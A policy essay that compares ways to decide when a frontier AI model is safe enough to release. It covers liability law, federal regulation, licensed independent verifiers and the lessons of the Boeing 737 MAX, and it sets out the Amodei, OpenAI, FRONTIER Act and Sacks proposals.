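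Lawsuits also come after the harm, and victims may struggle to show that a particular model caused it. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with safety laws, but he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation.

EU liability rules will become stricter on December 9, 2026, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The new rules treat software as a product, and a person injured by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, so European judges will also be defining "safe" when they decide injury cases.

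### Giving the decision to governments

The case for letting government define "safe" starts with people who don't use AI models but could still be harmed by them, for example in a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice. If people should have a say in serious risks that others impose on them, someone has to represent those who aren't customers. The developer is a poor representative because it earns money from release and bears only part of the harm. An elected government answers to everyone in the country, so it should decide how much risk is acceptable.

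Leading developers accept much of this argument. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development and that representative governments must ultimately set the rules. Amodei has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". These statements go against the companies' immediate interests, unless the companies expect to have a lot of influence over the rules.

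The argument also assumes that a government will use its power competently and fairly. The Commerce Department's treatment of Fable 5 gives reason to doubt that, since officials acted within about a day and never published their evidence. Supporters of regulation can reply that Commerce was improvising with powers meant for controlling exports. A law could require written reasons, a deadline and a chance to appeal. It could not make officials experts in virology or remove every political motive, but it could let a judge see what they relied on.

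Sacks objects that regulation would help China. He said in June that the United States could lose a lead of only six to nine months "if you try to have an FDA for AI," according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. There is evidence that the lead is small. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model in November that scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from a conservative site.

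But a 30-day review doesn't necessarily reduce the American lead by 30 days. The developer can continue training its next model while officials examine the previous one, unless the law also restricts training. A rule on internal use would reduce the lead more. Amodei answers the China objection by proposing tighter controls on the chips Chinese developers need, which would slow them and preserve some of the lead while American companies take more care.

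Other critics think regulation is too permissive. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In their view, no safeguard could make such a model acceptable, so no agency should be able to approve one.

The American government also represents only Americans. A virus or a network of hacking agents would spread across borders, but people in Kenya or Brazil have no vote on what risks the Commerce Department will tolerate. International agreements could reduce this problem, but someone would still have to decide what counts as safe until those agreements exist.

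### Licensing independent judges

In a third approach, elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists who don't sell AI models work out how to measure that risk and whether a company has stayed within the limit. The government licenses these specialists and can take their licences away.

One advantage of this is that different groups decide the moral question and the technical one. It also avoids writing tests into a law that Congress may not revise for ten years. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours licensing because it avoids "baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods while all serving one public standard.

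Competition might also make verifiers lenient. If a developer can choose among several licensed verifiers, it has a reason to hire the one most likely to approve its model, so verifiers could win business by being lenient. Personal and financial ties are another worry. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending METR is independent", citing its links with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no payment for assessing risks, but a licensed industry would need many more organisations, and few of them could rely on donations.

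Lawmakers can forbid verifiers and developers from owning shares in each other and require verifiers to disclose their funding. It is harder to punish a verifier for being wrong, because the most important mistakes are rare. Suppose a verifier approves models that together have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. There is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of no catastrophe in ten years. If none occurs, the verifier will look as good as a stricter competitor over that decade, and it will probably have more clients. The government would have to examine verifiers' methods instead of waiting for a disaster, and that takes some of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

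### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Amodei has suggested the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulating AI, because aircraft must pass technical inspections before they carry passengers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In practice, the FAA delegates much of this work, authorising some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that the company's designs meet federal rules. The government writes the standard, the company supplies the knowledge, and these employees are supposed to judge independently, so the system combines elements of all three approaches.

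It failed badly with the 737 MAX. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model, and it gave the MAX a program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The program still acted on readings from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. Faulty readings set off MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

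Commercial plans affected what Boeing was willing to call a significant change. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that the training materials left the program out as a result. A House committee's 2020 investigation also cited a survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

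The Boeing 737 MAX case is strong evidence against the idea that whoever understands a product best should judge its safety. Boeing's engineers understood the MAX better than the FAA, and the company kept some of that knowledge from the officials who needed it. Government authority alone was not enough either, because the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft but did not know enough to identify what it should reject.

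Delegation had worked much better before the crashes. No passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, while manufacturers did much of the checking. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who acted for it, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere. An AI equivalent might let companies run most of the tests, while a regulator approves the testers and hears from them directly.

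In one respect, AI companies are less constrained than Boeing was. Boeing checked its aircraft against government rules, including a limit on how often a catastrophic failure could happen, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic check their models against rules they wrote themselves. No American agency has to certify the result.

AI differs from aviation in other respects. Investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed, but may never learn that a particular chatbot helped someone make a weapon. AI safeguards also have to withstand thousands of people searching for ways to break them, which a wing does not. The MAX took about five years to certify, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other. A regulator that took as long as the FAA would still be testing models after people had stopped using them.

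Withdrawing a dangerous AI model can be easier or harder than grounding an aircraft, depending on whether the model's weights have been published. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, and airlines had to park hundreds of aircraft. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in a few hours, but if it had published the weights, no order could have recalled the copies people had downloaded.

### Four plans for the United States

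Amodei's plan gives the government the most power. In November 2026, he proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company. The law would also restrict the use of new models to build better ones and let an agency set the pace of development.

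That agency would probably be CAISSI, the former CAISI. According to Hot Air's summary, the agency would set capability thresholds and the protections each one requires. It could block the training or release of a model that was too capable for its protections, even if the model posed no immediate danger. Amodei does not limit how long a block could last, but officials would have to follow a defined administrative process.

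The waiting period for building better models would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days", during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This would not delay a release directly, but later models would probably arrive later. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is consistent with its view that a company shouldn't slow down much more than its competitors, but it means that nobody has yet tried the longer wait.

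Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the reports and audits would have enough force. He worries that xAI or Meta could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously.

OpenAI also wants mandatory federal testing but would leave the final decision with the developer. Under its June blueprint, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not say how long the deadline should be.

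Testers could run out of time to test a dangerous model, as they could under De Mooy's proposed time limit, so OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen CAISI before making the tests mandatory. OpenAI later asked governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". For these bars to be binding, some authority would need the power to enforce them, which CAISI would not have under the June plan.

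The most detailed proposal is in Congress. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, it would have given CAISI $100 million a year and had it license independent verifiers. On July 23, they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Under that bill, a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license the verifiers instead.

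The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines what is acceptable, unlike most companies' frameworks. Under the bill, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking account of how likely and how large each is. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier to judge continually whether they met this standard. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard.

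The definition is clearer than "sufficiently minimize", but it could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost would be $100 billion, so the model would pass. If ten such models passed and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10%. The people who benefited might also not be the ones who suffered the disaster. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would avoid some of these problems, though it might forbid a model that could save millions of lives.

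The bill also affects the argument from marginal risk, because it excludes information that people can get elsewhere only if the other source isn't an AI model. If a rival had already released a free model that could guide someone through growing a virus, Heron's developer could not use that exclusion. But the same definition covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", and the developer might argue that a free model makes the assistance public. Courts or the Under Secretary would have to decide which reading was right.

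A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend its development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a rapid hearing and then go to court. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per day.

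These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Commerce could still have suspended Fable 5 quickly, but only if it found an impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before doing so, unless the danger was too urgent.

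Sacks would leave the decision with the companies. He replied "Go ahead" in September to Amodei's call for a slower pace. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most advanced models, so they can slow down without a new law or an exemption from competition rules. The duopoly claim looks weaker since Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn. If several companies have similarly advanced models, each may be willing to wait only if the others do.

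Sacks does not oppose every rule. He told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea if the auditors had no ties to AI companies (凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026). He also told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

| Plan | Who defines "safe" | Who can delay a release | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
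| Amodei's five principles | A federal agency | The agency, as well as the company | Until the model meets the requirements |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The company, with standards and advice from CAISI | CAISI, only while it finishes its evaluation | Up to a deadline that Congress would set |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, with licensed verifiers applying its definition | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
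| Sacks | The company, with courts judging after any harm | The company | As long as it chooses |

The plans would treat Heron very differently. Its classifier lets ten people a year get help growing a dangerous virus. Under Sacks's approach, the developer could release Heron immediately and would answer to a court if someone died. Under OpenAI's, CAISI might recommend a better classifier, and the developer could publish that advice and release Heron anyway. The FRONTIER Act would have a verifier weigh Heron's benefits against the risk from those ten people, but Commerce could suspend the model only if the danger was imminent. Under Amodei's plan, the agency could keep Heron off the market until fewer than ten people a year could get that help, or until none could.

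As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. OpenAI wants one national standard for these risks, while Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum in most areas so that states can be stricter. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, which Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

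On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not public by the end of the month. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce the bill again. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what they will do about AI and that states may move faster.

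### Rules that favour large companies

Strict rules can protect the companies that helped write them. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the technology blogger Rod Trent argues that audits, reporting deadlines and government approval all favour companies with more staff, lawyers and contacts with officials. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $30 billion, but 20% from one earning $100 million. Trent accepts that the dangers are real but objects that Anthropic's remedies always add "more process around the firms that already won".

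The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's continuous verification, which applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Franklin, one of the Act's sponsors, as saying it covered only a "handful of companies". Smaller developers would have fewer duties, but anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would still have to publish a report on the model's risks.

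Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models that use at least 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on research. Hot Air quotes a complaint that this computing threshold is only about 1% of what today's frontier models use, and that the rules would therefore reach far beyond the frontier. The complaint leaves out the revenue and spending condition. Most startups would not meet it, although a well-funded one could cross the spending limit before it had many customers.

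Some of the proposed rules would hurt the leading companies most. A 60-to-90-day wait before using a powerful new model for research would not slow a company that has no such model, and would give it time to catch up. Licensing and approval are more likely to protect incumbents, because a newcomer would have to build safeguards and relationships with verifiers that its rivals already had.

Exempting small companies also creates a safety risk. A small developer could use distillation to copy some of a larger model's dangerous abilities while staying below every limit on revenue, spending and computing power. The Decoder reported that Anthropic suggests reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing limits on computing power with tests of what a model can do. Such tests would catch the small developer's model, but a company with 12 employees might then face the same review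 as OpenAI.
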